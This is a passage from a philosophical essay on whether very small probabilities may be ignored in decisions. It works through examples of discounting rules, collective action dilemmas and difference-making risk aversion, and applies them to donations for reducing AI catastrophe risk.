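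One could defend a broad category by arguing that everyone dies in both cases, which matters far more than how or when they die. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* merges prizes of similar size before discounting, and the same method would group all the states in which an act saves roughly as many people. This justifies the grouping better than the label "AI catastrophe" does, but it also widens the category. If the law had some chance of preventing a nuclear war that killed everyone, that would belong in the group too. Someone must still decide how similar two gains have to be, and that decision could determine whether an act near the threshold counts.

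### Two space programmes

Baseline state discounting can also rank one option above another even though it is never better and sometimes worse. In Kosonen's example, the Earth will be habitable for another billion years, and humanity can choose one of two space programmes with the same small cost. The table shows humanity's remaining lifespan in billions of years, depending on which of four events happens, and leaves out the cost.

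| Event | Probability | Doing nothing | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better if the second event happens and equally good otherwise. Let the threshold be just above 2 per cent. Compared with doing nothing, programme 1 has a 2 per cent chance of extending humanity's lifespan to five billion years, which is too small to count. Programme 2 has only a 1 per cent chance of this, which is also too small. Without those cases, the expected lifespans are

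Programme 1: (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.98 = 1.03

Programme 2: (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.99 = 1.04.

The rule chooses programme 2, which violates statewise dominance. Programme 1's larger benefit in the second event makes the rule rank it lower, because the rule includes a 4 per cent chance of two billion years but ignores a 2 per cent chance of five billion. Lexical discounting has the same problem with the $10 and $100 prizes.

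The rule can go wrong even without the example's lifespans of different lengths, when we go back to the three columns and ask only whether a catastrophe happens. Take two safeguards that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The first can do no harm, while the second also has a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing one. If V is the value of avoiding catastrophe, the first safeguard scores 0.001V. With Buffon's threshold, the rule deletes the states in which the second backfires and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so the second scores 0.00100009V and ranks above the harmless one.

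This mistake disappears if we leave out the scaling, as Bernoulli did. The safeguards then tie, and the tiebreaker picks the harmless one. The rule still fails in the space example, where the expected gains without scaling are 0.03 billion years for programme 1 and 0.04 billion for programme 2.

### Trimming gains and losses

Tail discounting solved the equivalent problems for outcomes, and Kosonen describes a difference-making version of it. Baseline tail discounting works out how much better or worse an act is than doing nothing in each state. It then orders these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, cuts a probability of t from each end and averages the rest. If the only thing at stake is a catastrophe, the greatest losses are the cases where the act causes one and the greatest gains are the cases where it averts one. The score is then

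score = V × [max(p+ − t, 0) − max(p- − t, 0)] / (1 − 2t),

where max(p+ − t, 0) is the part of p+ above the threshold, or zero if there is none.

If a safeguard has a p+ of 10 in 10,000 and no chance of harm, Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 reduces its p+ to 9 in 10,000. The rule ignores the donor's 1 in 10 billion chance entirely, along with the stranger's chance of turning the coin. Dividing the catastrophe into hours doesn't change the result, as with ordinary tail discounting.

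Baseline tail discounting also respects statewise dominance, for the same reason tail discounting does. In the space example, cutting 2 per cent from each end leaves both programmes with a 3 per cent chance of an extra billion years. They tie, and the tiebreaker correctly picks programme 1.

But this rule violates stochastic dominance, as two policies for reducing a 10 per cent risk show:

| Cases in a million | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
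|---|---|---|
| Averts a catastrophe (p+) | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Causes a catastrophe (p-) | 0 | 90 |
| Remaining risk | 99,000 | 99,010 |
| Part of p+ above Buffon's threshold | 900 | 980 |
| Part of p- above Buffon's threshold | 0 | 0 |

Policy 2 leaves a higher chance of catastrophe, but the rule favors it because the threshold excludes all of its harm and only some of its good. This is worrying in a field where well-meant work can backfire. A government that followed the rule could keep choosing policies with slightly larger benefits while ignoring their chance of causing disaster.

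Kosonen describes a closely related rule, baseline stochastic discounting, which she says must also violate stochastic dominance in some cases. When a gain or loss is too unlikely to count, this rule treats it as if it were only as large as the greatest gain or loss that is likely enough. She compares a sure gain of $1 with a gamble that has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. With a threshold of 2 per cent, an agent following the rule ignores the loss and takes the gamble, however much money they already have.

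An outcome-based version of the same rule applies to the agent's final wealth. Someone with $2,000 is certain to end up with at least $1,000, even if she loses the gamble. Under this version, the loss therefore counts and she should take the dollar. Kosonen thinks the baseline version better captures why people want to discount small probabilities, since it stops a tiny chance of a huge loss from deciding what they do. In this example, though, the loss that the baseline version ignores is what makes the gamble a bad bet on average.

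### What doing nothing means

Baseline rules need a fixed idea of what doing nothing is, and an AI company may not have one. Suppose that a company's systems have a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it carries on without a certain safeguard, 0.8 in 10,000 with the safeguard, and none if it stops. Carrying on makes the most money and stopping makes the least. With Buffon's threshold, baseline state discounting gives a different answer for each way of understanding "doing nothing":

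| Doing nothing means | What counts | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on without the safeguard | Stopping averts a catastrophe in 1.5 cases in 10,000 | Stop |
| Keeping the safeguard | Only the money, since the risks differ by 0.7 or 0.8 in 10,000 | Carry on without the safeguard |
| Staying closed | Carrying on without the safeguard causes a catastrophe in 1.5 cases in 10,000 | Reopen with the safeguard |

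If doing nothing means keeping the company's current policy, the rule's recommendation changes each time the company follows it, even though the facts about the technology stay the same. Under the rule, a company with the safeguard should drop it to save money. It should then shut down, because the whole 1.5 in 10,000 now counts. After that, it should reopen with the safeguard, and then drop the safeguard again.

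A fixed baseline would stop this, but someone has to choose it, and the reasons a baseline might seem natural don't explain why it should determine whether a company shuts down or keeps building. Stopping might seem natural because it involves no action, and carrying on because it requires no new decision.

Whether the money pump works also depends on the baseline. In the urn example, a tail discounter paid a trader not to offer her an escape from a ruinous coin toss. Kosonen notes in a footnote that baseline rules can avoid this if the person already holds the risky ticket and keeping it counts as doing nothing. Compared with keeping the ticket, letting the trader cancel the toss has a 1 per cent chance of saving her a million dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing her one dollar. The rule ignores both chances, so under the tiebreaker she does not pay the trader. But if she starts with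 no ticket and someone offers her the same series of choices, she pays as before.

### Small acts with unpredictable effects

Another problem for difference-making rules is that ordinary acts may be much more likely to change history than they seem. A phone call delays someone by a minute, which changes whom he meets, and after a few decades different people may be running the AI companies. If so, the call averts a catastrophe in some states and causes one in others. The caller can't tell which it will do, so her best estimate of d is close to zero, even though p+ and p- could both be large.

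Take an extreme version in which any act shuffles events so thoroughly that whether a catastrophe happens after it is independent of whether one would have happened without it. With a 10 per cent risk, a phone call then has

p+ = 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent

p- = 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent

d = 0.

A $10,000 donation to AI safety would have almost the same p+ and p-, but a d of, say, 1 in 10 billion. Both probabilities are hundreds of times Buffon's threshold, so baseline state discounting ignores nothing and values the donation at dV, its full expected value. Baseline tail discounting cuts t from both p+ and p-. The cuts cancel, leaving dV / (1 − 2t), the same value that tail discounting gives.

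The effects don't need to be this extreme. If the donation's side effects avert catastrophes in 2 cases in 10,000 and cause them in almost exactly as many, both probabilities are above Buffon's threshold. Even in the case of the stranger in the alley, if God tosses an ordinary coin, whose fall depends on tiny movements of the air, handing over a wallet could easily change how it lands. Paying then has a p+ and a p- of about 25 per cent each. The rule counts both, so the expected rescue of five people is again a reason to pay.

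This problem doesn't appear in the standard examples because they leave out the possibility of harm. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophy paper on stochastic dominance, represents a long shot at preventing existential catastrophe as a small chance p of enabling astronomically many lives, and otherwise no effect. In that model p is both p+ and d. Kosonen's table for the AI donation also has no column for harm, and it gives the middle column a probability equal to the net reduction in risk. She says state discounting captures the idea of ignoring very small changes in probability. This is true of her examples. But if an act has large and nearly equal chances of averting and causing a catastrophe, it changes the probability of catastrophe very little, and state discounting still counts both chances in full.

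A discounter could apply the threshold to d instead. A reader's comment on a forum summary of the Global Priorities Institute version of Kosonen's paper favours something like this, arguing that if the probabilities matter at all, it could be because of how they differ between the available options. The phone call, the donation and the stranger's offer would then all have too small a d to count, however much they rearrange events. This seems closer to what sceptics of AI safety have in mind. They worry that a donation does too little to make a catastrophe less likely, and rarely that it has too little effect on history of any kind. Applying the threshold to d also chooses the right one of the two policies above, since it compares net reductions of 1,000 and 990 in a million.

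But applying the threshold to d does not solve the other problems. The options in the malaria and AI company examples need not have both a p+ and a p-, so each option's chance of changing the outcome is the same size as its effect on the risk. Comparing options in pairs by d therefore produces the same circle of malaria nets, pure programme and mixed programme. Comparing them with a baseline still makes the company's decision depend on what counts as doing nothing.

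The philosopher Christian Tarsney has a broader account of fanaticism, which covers both simple bets that either succeed or fail and slight shifts of probability from much worse outcomes to much better ones. According to a summary of his Global Priorities Institute paper, the version of discounting he finds most plausible for avoiding this kind of fanaticism allows circular preferences, so he remains sceptical of it.

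## What happens when many people each ignore their small chance

Difference-making discounting can lead a group of people into a disaster that all of them want to prevent. Kosonen shows this with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many people each control a defence system that costs a little to launch and has a tiny chance of deflecting the asteroid. She gives no figures, so suppose there are five million systems, each with an independent one in a million chance of success. If everyone launches, the chance that at least one system works is

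1 − 0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent.

Suppose every operator's threshold, t, is 1 in 100,000. An operator who expects nobody else to launch has a 1 in a million chance of making the difference. If she expects everyone else to launch, her chance is only about 1 in 148 million, because the others will probably stop the asteroid without her. Both chances are below t, so she ignores them and saves herself the cost of launching. All five million operators reason the same way, so nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

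Operators who maximised expected value would all launch. With eight billion lives at stake, a launch saves 8,000 people in expectation if nobody else launches, and still saves about 54 if everybody does.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We dilemmas. They arise when each member of a group does better by a moral theory's standards, but the group as a whole does worse by those same standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner pursues his own interest and both end up worse off. The asteroid operators, by contrast, all want to save the Earth and accept the same theory, yet by following it they bring about the outcome they consider worst.

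Ignoring small chances of doing harm can be just as disastrous. Suppose that AI developers release 1,000 systems, and each release has an independent 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If every developer ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, they all ignore this danger. But the chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe is 8.6 per cent.

Small chances can also add up across the possible victims of a single act. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone at a crowded celebration fires a gun into the air, which excites everyone for a few seconds. Suppose the crowd has 100,000 people and the falling bullet has a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting each of them. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, each person should welcome the shot for their own sake, even though it has an even chance of hitting somebody.

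### Does tail discounting avoid the disaster?

Tail discounting does much better in the asteroid case. An operator who follows it ignores her own launch only if the Earth's total chance of survival is below t, because survival is then in the discounted tail. About ten launches raise that chance to 1 in 100,000, so an operator who expects ten others to launch gives full weight to her own 1 in a million chance. She also does so if she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone else will launch. Under tail discounting, the operators all stay at home only if each is almost certain that hardly anyone else will act.

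Kosonen uses a separate example for rules that ignore unlikely outcomes. Many asteroids are approaching, each with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, and each defence system can target only one of them. If an operator treats a collision with her asteroid as a separate outcome, she ignores it, which is a problem for naive discounting. Tail discounting groups equally bad outcomes together, so the relevant probability is the chance that at least one asteroid hits. With five million asteroids and a one in a million chance for each, that chance is 99.3 per cent, and tail discounting counts every interception in full.

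Each-We dilemmas are therefore mainly a problem for difference-making discounting, the form that sceptics of AI safety need.

### Voting

People often defend voting by appealing to its expected benefits. Suppose ten million people vote, and a better government would be worth $100 to each of them, or $1 billion in total. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, it is worth $100 in expectation. Parfit used this kind of argument to show that a tiny chance of deciding an election can be a good reason to vote. Someone who treats chances below 1 in 100,000 as zero can't use this argument.

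If all voters were discounters, though, the result would be less extreme than in the asteroid case. An operator's chance of stopping the asteroid never rises above one in a million, however many others stay at home, whereas each remaining vote becomes more likely to decide the election as turnout falls. With N voters, the chance of deciding it is between 1/N and 10/N, so turnout would fall until somewhere between 100,000 and a million people were voting. If it fell further, the others would have a reason to vote. The greater danger is that only some people discount, because a bad party with a million supporters who always vote could then defeat a good one with nine million supporters who stay at home.

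### One person's repeated choices

Small chances can also add up over one person's life. In 2016 the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs used this as an objection to discounting. Suppose a button pays you $1 each time you press it and has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing you. If you ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, you ignore the danger of each press and keep pressing. But if you plan to press it a million times, you have a 99.3 per cent chance of dying before you finish.

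*Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives a more ordinary example. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, or 2 in a billion per mile. A driver who considered each mile separately could ignore the danger every time and never wear a seat belt. Yet her chance of dying in a car crash over her lifetime is about 1 in 100.

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton both defend discounting. Smith thinks people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to, while Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that they should. Both say that a person must consider relevantly similar choices together, and must not ignore a danger if its total probability across those choices is above the threshold. Under this rule, you could press the button once. But a plan to press it twice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing you, which is large enough to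 count, and few people would accept that risk for $2.

This answer requires some way to decide which choices are similar. Driving to work today is clearly similar to driving to work tomorrow, but it is less clear whether the driver should also add in the risks of swimming and eating shellfish. If she adds up every risk she will ever take, the total chance of death is 100 per cent, so she can't ignore any of them.

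Kosonen points out that Smith and Monton also assume that a rational person can commit herself to later choices, so that someone who decides never to press the button more than once can stick to that decision. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* adds that if the driver talks herself out of wearing a seat belt today for a reason that applies to every journey, she will probably go without one again, so today's decision partly causes the added risk over her lifetime. The commenter thinks this explains why she should wear the seat belt, but doubts that it applies to existential risk, because a single donor has far less influence over humanity's strategy than over her own habits.

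Judging choices as a group could also undermine all discounting of small probabilities. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that all but the most risk-averse people, when they think about a whole series of decisions, would want to maximise expected value in every one of them. If the series should guide each choice, they should maximise expected value in the choice they face now. The argument is strong for choices like wearing a seat belt, where a lifetime is long enough for small chances to add up. It is weaker for a 1 in 10 billion chance, because someone who took such a chance every day for eighty years would still almost certainly never succeed.

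### Considering the group's chance

The operators can avoid disaster by asking whether together they have a good enough chance of stopping the asteroid. Kosonen calls this collective difference-making. On this view, a person should take other people's choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of changing the outcome. She describes two versions.

One version of discounting lowers everyone's threshold until Each-We dilemmas no longer arise. If 10,000 people each ignore an independent chance just below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, they give up a combined chance of about 63 per cent. If all eight billion people alive did the same with Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, they would give up a combined chance of only about 1 in 250,000.

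The other version keeps the same threshold but compares it with the group's total chance. It extends what Smith and Monton say about one person's choices to the choices of different people. An operator reasons as if she had to make all five million launch decisions herself, one after another. Since the launches taken together would probably succeed, she should not ignore the small chance that her own makes the difference.

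Kosonen uses collective difference-making to answer the No Difference Argument against working on existential risk. If collective difference-making is right, the donor should consider what she and others can do together, and $1 billion spent on AI safety could plausibly lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. If it is wrong, discounting leads groups into avoidable catastrophes, which makes discounting implausible. Kosonen concludes that either way, discounting gives the donor no good reason to dismiss AI safety.

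Whether AI safety passes the collective test depends on the threshold and the size of the group. A 1 in 100,000 chance is above Condorcet's threshold but only a tenth of Buffon's. To reach Buffon's threshold, the group would have to spend $10 billion, if each dollar were equally effective. But if the baseline risk is 10 per cent rather than the cautious 0.1 per cent, $1 billion could be enough.

Even if AI safety passes the collective difference-making test, the donor may still have reason to give her money to something else. The test only rules out treating her chance as zero. She must then compare the expected benefits, and on the cautious estimate malaria nets do more good unless she also counts enough future lives.

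### Could discounters accept the disaster?

A discounter could reject collective difference-making and accept that groups will sometimes do badly. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) favours difference-making discounting and finds fanaticism so counterintuitive that few alternatives could be worse. By that standard, a theory that occasionally leads five million people to do badly as a group might still be better than one that requires paying Pascal's mugger.

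Expected value theory also has Each-We dilemmas if the population is infinite. Suppose infinitely many people each have a switch, and anyone who flips theirs gets a small reward. If infinitely many people flip their switches, everyone goes to hell; otherwise, everyone goes to heaven. One more flip can never turn a finite number of flips into an infinite number, so each person gains the reward and does no harm by flipping. People who maximise expected value therefore all flip and go to hell. So Each-We dilemmas alone don't refute a theory, unless we also want to give up expected value. But discounters can bring about a disaster with only five million people, which is a much more serious problem for anyone who wants advice about the real world.

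Discounters can make these disasters rarer by using a very low threshold, but then they can no longer ignore AI safety. To dismiss the donor's 1 in 10 billion chance, they need a threshold above 1 in 10 billion. If each of the eight billion people alive had an independent 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, their combined chance would be about 55 per cent, but if they all used such a threshold, they would all do nothing and lose that chance. This calculation strengthens Kosonen's case because it doesn't depend on which version of collective difference-making one prefers.

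The example requires eight billion people with independent chances, and there may be no real problem like that. Someone who discounts small probabilities only as a practical rule for ordinary life could therefore dismiss it. But the example still matters if discounting is meant to be a basic principle of rationality, because such a principle should also hold in unusual cases.

### Why care about a chance you don't control?

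A consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their consequences alone, can object to collective difference-making itself. An operator controls only one system, so her two options are to launch it or stay at home. The 99.3 per cent figure is the chance of success if five million people launch, which is not one of her options. If she knows that nobody else will launch, her best chance of success is one in a million. It is hard to see why the higher chance from an option she doesn't have should affect her choice.

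The objection looks stronger when we compare her chance in two situations. If there is only one defence system, no one else can save the world. She has a one in a million chance of doing so, and collective difference-making with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 allows her to stay at home. If there are five million systems and everyone else launches, the view requires her to launch too, although her chance of making the difference is 148 times smaller than in the first case.

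This doesn't apply to a government that can order all five million launches. For a government, the 99.3 per cent is the chance that its own decision makes the difference, so it should give the order even if it is a strict discounter. Likewise, a legislature deciding whether to spend $10 billion on AI safety can consider the effect of the whole sum, but a private donor has to explain why the effect of other people's money should influence what she does with her own.

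Kosonen surveys several possible explanations. One is that groups have reasons to act, just as individuals do, even if their members have never coordinated and never will. The operators as a group have a reason to stop the asteroid, so each has a reason to do her part. This fits how people often think about shared duties such as paying taxes. But it isn't obvious that a person should do her part when she knows the others won't do theirs. An operator who launches alone still has a one in a million chance, even if the group ought to have acted.

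The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that people can help bring about an outcome without making the difference. Her account requires that the outcome is still open, that it could depend partly on how many people act, and that nobody can yet be sure whether enough of them will. Under those conditions, a vote for the better candidate can help her win even if she wins by thousands of votes. Nefsky thinks this is the main reason to vote, rather than the remote chance that one vote decides the election.

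Nefsky's account fits voting better than it fits the asteroid case, because votes add up while each defence system hits or misses on its own. She has doubted that cases where each person has a separate chance of triggering the result are problems of collective harm at all. AI safety includes work of both kinds. A campaign for a law needs many supporters, so each of them can help in her sense. But if the problem requires a single technical breakthrough, the researchers who don't find it may be more like operators whose systems missed.

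Rule-consequentialism offers a different ground, which is that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule to launch would save the world if generally accepted, unlike a rule to ignore small chances. Kosonen presumes that "mitigate existential risks" would be a good rule for the same reason. Act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, will reply that nobody can choose which rules everyone else accepts. When most people ignore the ideal rule, someone who follows it can do less good than she otherwise would.

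The philosopher Joseph Mendola argued in 1986 that it is too strict to require that a theory never produce a disaster if everyone follows it. Aliens or machines could punish people for following any given theory, and then even a consequentialist theory would have terrible consequences if everyone followed it. His argument makes it harder to reject discounting just because a group of discounters could do badly. But the asteroid disaster happens without any such punishment, because the operators ignore chances that add up.

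### Evidence about what others will do

Evidential decision theory is a more direct answer to the consequentialist. Under this theory, people should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that they choose it. Under its rival, causal decision theory, only what the act causes matters. If an operator thinks much like the others, her decision to launch is evidence that they will launch too, even though it doesn't cause them to. In the extreme case where they all decide exactly as she does, the Earth has a 99.3 per cent chance of survival if she launches and none if she stays at home. The group's chance is then relevant to her own choice between launching and staying at home.

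A much weaker connection between the operators' choices can be enough. Suppose the operator expects almost none of the nearly five million others to launch, but would expect nine more of them to launch if she found herself launching. Her launching is then associated with a rise of about 10 in a million in the chance of survival, which meets her threshold of 1 in 100,000.

At Condorcet's threshold, the AI donor's $10,000 donation would have to be evidence for about 69,000 donations of the same size. Few of the people who could make them have considered the question, and she has little reason to think they will reason as she does. A new researcher is in a better position. In a field of 350 people, she has a 50 in a million chance of averting catastrophe under the logarithmic model, so even at Buffon's threshold her decision only needs to be evidence that two more people like her will join.

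Some supporters of evidential decision theory also consider similar agents in distant parts of the universe. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many people who face the same choice and think in the same way, and a donor can treat her decision as evidence about what all of them will do. The philosopher William MacAskill and four co-authors have argued that an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is correct should generally follow the evidential theory, even if she thinks the causal theory is more likely to be correct. Their reason is that other people's correlated choices raise the stakes only if the evidential theory is true. Someone who discounts small probabilities may distrust an argument that relies on high stakes, but she can't use discounting to dismiss this one unless she thinks evidential decision theory is almost certainly wrong.

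### Distant planets and the limits of the group

If distant people's choices count, collective difference-making violates separability, the principle that what happens in places we cannot affect should not change which of our options is better. In a second asteroid case, Kosonen imagines that every inhabited planet has its own asteroid and a single defence system that is very unlikely to work. Suppose again that the chance is one in a million and the threshold is 1 in 100,000. If we are alone in the universe, we should not launch. If astronomers discover five million inhabited planets in the same position, our own chance of survival stays the same, but we should now launch because the chance that at least one planet survives is 99.3 per cent.

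Leaving out the distant planets brings back the Each-We dilemma. Everyone on every planet stays at home and dies, although they could almost certainly have saved at least one planet. Kosonen sees a trade-off in which taking more people into account reduces the number of Each-We dilemmas a person faces, but makes distant events change what she should do more often. If the group is large enough, she may never be able to discount anything, which would bring back the muggings that discounting was meant to stop.

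Violating separability may not be a decisive objection to collective difference-making. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell has shown that, given a modest further assumption, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, so defenders of dominance have to give up separability anyway. But the conflict he found arises when nearby and distant outcomes are correlated. Collective difference-making violates separability even when the outcomes on each planet are entirely independent, which Kosonen suggests might be worse.

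It is also unclear who belongs to the group on Earth. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals or AI systems. Under evidential decision theory, others belong to the extent that they resemble the agent. Another approach includes only those engaged in the same collective endeavour, which would exclude aliens we have never met. The limits of an endeavour can also be vague. If the group that can reduce AI risk includes the companies that build AI, its chance of success is large, because those companies could remove most of the risk by stopping. But it would be strange for a donor's $10,000 to count because a company she cannot influence could shut down.

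*Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats a $10 donation to reduce existential risk as part of humanity's strategy, which might cost $1 trillion. But it ignores a researcher who lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰, and one could ask why he isn't part of the strategy too. A sensible answer is to compare what many similar contributions would achieve. On the cautious estimate for AI safety, $10 from each of a billion people would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, if every dollar had the same effect. A billion researchers like him would lower it by only 1 in 100 billion. This test gives reasonable results here, but it needs some way to decide which contributions are similar and how many to imagine.

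Even if the group is clearly defined, nobody knows how many people face choices with tiny chances of success. Kosonen describes how this makes the reasoning circular. Suppose an agent thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face such choices. If she ignores that probability, she treats the group as small, and so is right to ignore small chances. If she doesn't ignore it, she treats the group as large, and so is right not to ignore them. Each policy supports itself, so collective difference-making doesn't determine which one she should adopt.

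### When everyone fails together

The group's chance in the asteroid case is high because the defence systems work or fail independently. Pascal's mugger, by contrast, either has magical powers or doesn't. If the probability that he does is 1 in a quadrillion, then even if a million people pay him, the probability that any of them gets a reward is still 1 in a quadrillion. Collective difference-making therefore allows all of them to keep their money. Barrett similarly imagines research on a mythical substance that has a one in a billion billion chance of producing a vast and happy future. Adding more laboratories doesn't help if the substance doesn't exist.

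Safety efforts may fall between the asteroid and the mugger. They can fail separately, because one research group picks a bad approach, or together, because the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time. Let s be the chance that the problem is solvable, and let c be the chance that a single effort succeeds if it is. One effort then succeeds with a probability of s × c, while n efforts succeed with a probability of

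s × [1 − (1 − c)ⁿ],

which can never be higher than s. The table applies this to five million efforts. In every row, a single effort has a one in a million chance of success.

| Chance that the problem is solvable (s) | Chance for each effort if it is (c) | Chance that at least one of five million succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
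| 1 in a million | Certain | 1 in a million |

A person's own chance therefore doesn't determine what her group can achieve. If the operators were in the situation described in the bottom row, they could all stay at home and together lose only a one in a million chance. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has suggested that maximising expected value is a good policy for countless people, since even their wildest gambles will eventually succeed. Kosonen replies that this is true only if the gambles are sufficiently independent.

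For AI, the group's chance of averting a catastrophe is at most q × s, where q is the baseline risk and s is the chance that the problem is solvable. Suppose q is 10 per cent and a pessimist thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing anyone does will work. The limit is then 1 in 100, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. To get below the threshold, she would have to put s below 1 in 1,000. If q is only 0.1 per cent, s need only be below 1 in 10. So someone who thinks that the risk is slight and the problem probably unsolvable can ignore AI safety under Buffon's threshold, even when she considers everyone's efforts together.

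This is only an upper limit, and reaching it could take more money and time than people will ever spend. Safety efforts also share causes of failure besides the problem's difficulty. Companies might ignore a solution that makes their products slower, or most researchers might rely on the same mistaken assumption. Efforts of different kinds share fewer of these causes. For example, a law that keeps companies from building a dangerous system could work even if nobody learns how to make the system safe.

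Harm from safety work could be correlated too. If warnings about AI encourage people to build it sooner, the campaigners who issue those warnings may all be adding to the same danger. Collective difference-making would require each campaigner to consider the chance that the whole movement causes a catastrophe, as well as the chance that it prevents one.

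## Whether it is reasonable to care about one's own difference

The operators in the asteroid case all want the Earth to survive, but each decides by asking what her own launch would change. Many people think about doing good this way. MacAskill once described effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, as an attempt to make the biggest difference one can. In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue that this way of talking can be misleading, because someone who wants to make a difference may end up wanting something other than a better world.

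They call a person purely benevolent if she prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. Purely benevolent people who agree about what is good share a single aim. A desire to make a difference gives them separate aims, because each wants to be the one who brings about the improvement.

### The drowning child and the landslide

Abdullah and Jacinta are walking past a pond when they see a child drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed to save the child. Jacinta wants to do good, so she jumps in before he can.

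Jacinta is trying to increase her direct causal impact, the good she brings about herself. If she had compared outcomes instead, she would have stayed on the bank, because the child is better off when she leaves the rescue to Abdullah. A researcher makes the same mistake by competing for a safety job that a better candidate would otherwise take. The difference-making rules for discounting all compare outcomes, so Jacinta's case doesn't count against them.

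Comparing outcomes can still lead to strange wishes. Jon hears about a landslide in the next town and can join the rescue. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two people and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because then he will save more people.

Greaves and colleagues show how odd this is with an example about Jon's own health. Suppose he has one of two illnesses. The serious one will take 20 years off his life, and treatment can restore six of them. The milder one will take three years, and treatment can restore two. Nobody would hope for the serious illness, and die 13 years sooner, just so that treatment could restore more years. Jon's hope about the landslide is at least harmless, since he can't control how bad it is and will help either way. A desire to make a difference does more harm when people are unsure what their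 acts will achieve.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

A person is risk-averse about some quantity if she prefers a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average. For example, she would rather have $100 for sure than an even chance of $50 or $150. Difference-making risk aversion is risk aversion about how much good one does oneself. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes it as an aversion to our actions doing no tangible good or causing harm, and distinguishes it from an aversion to the world ending up in one of its worst states.

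These attitudes lead to opposite decisions about fire insurance. A policy pays out only if the house burns down, so the premium will probably achieve nothing. A homeowner who hated the thought of wasting the premium would see the policy as a bad gamble, while one who hated the thought of losing everything would buy it.

AI safety work is similar. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 100 million chance of saving all eight billion people alive, which is worth 32 times the 2.5 lives that malaria nets would save. Economists often model risk aversion by taking the square root of a quantity, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. If the donor is risk-averse about the lives she herself saves, her options score

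Nets: √2.5 = 1.58

AI safety: (1 / 100,000,000) × √8,000,000,000 = 0.0009,

and the nets win by a factor of almost 1,800. Now suppose that she is risk-averse about how many people are alive, whoever saves them. Adding 2.5 people to eight billion raises the square root by only 0.000014, while the AI donation still adds 0.0009. AI safety now wins by a factor of 64, which is twice its advantage in expected lives.

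Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that risk aversion about the world doesn't always favour preventing extinction. In the earlier example with a 40 per cent chance of a terrible future, survival is worth 0.6V − 0.4V = 0.2V. Someone who gives bad outcomes double weight would value it at 0.6V − 0.8V = −0.2V.

Difference-making risk aversion also leads people to spread their donations. Mustafa has $1,000 and is choosing between a malaria charity and a deworming charity. He thinks each has an even chance of doing no good, and that the malaria charity does slightly more good on average. If the two charities' chances are independent, splitting the money lowers his chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 per cent. But other donors already fund both charities, so splitting his $1,000 mainly protects Mustafa from having achieved nothing, and does little to protect the children the charities serve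 if one of them fails.

### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that difference-making risk aversion can lead someone to reject an option that is better for the world. The numbers in the table are amounts of goodness, and x is a small bonus.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
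| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A and C both give the world an even chance of 10 or 20, so a benevolent person should be indifferent between them. B is C with a bonus, so it is better than C and therefore than A. In technical terms, B stochastically dominates A.

But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while B makes no difference if it lands heads. Someone who takes the square root of the difference she makes gives A a score of √10, or 3.16. She gives B half of √(20 + x), which is about 2.24 when x is tiny. She will choose A unless x is at least 20. (The working paper by Greaves and colleagues puts the limit at 2.5, which seems to be a slip.)

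B looks like a gamble because all of its benefit comes if the coin lands tails, when the world would otherwise be worth nothing. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post by someone with considerable sympathy for difference-making risk aversion, suggests the reply that choosing A isn't certain to make things worse, since the world is better under A if the coin lands heads. One might care only about avoiding options that are never better and sometimes worse, and difference-making risk aversion already avoids those. This reply works only if it matters whether the good outcome comes with heads or tails, and someone who only wants a better world and has no idea how the coin will land has no reason to care about that.

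### Rio and Renzo

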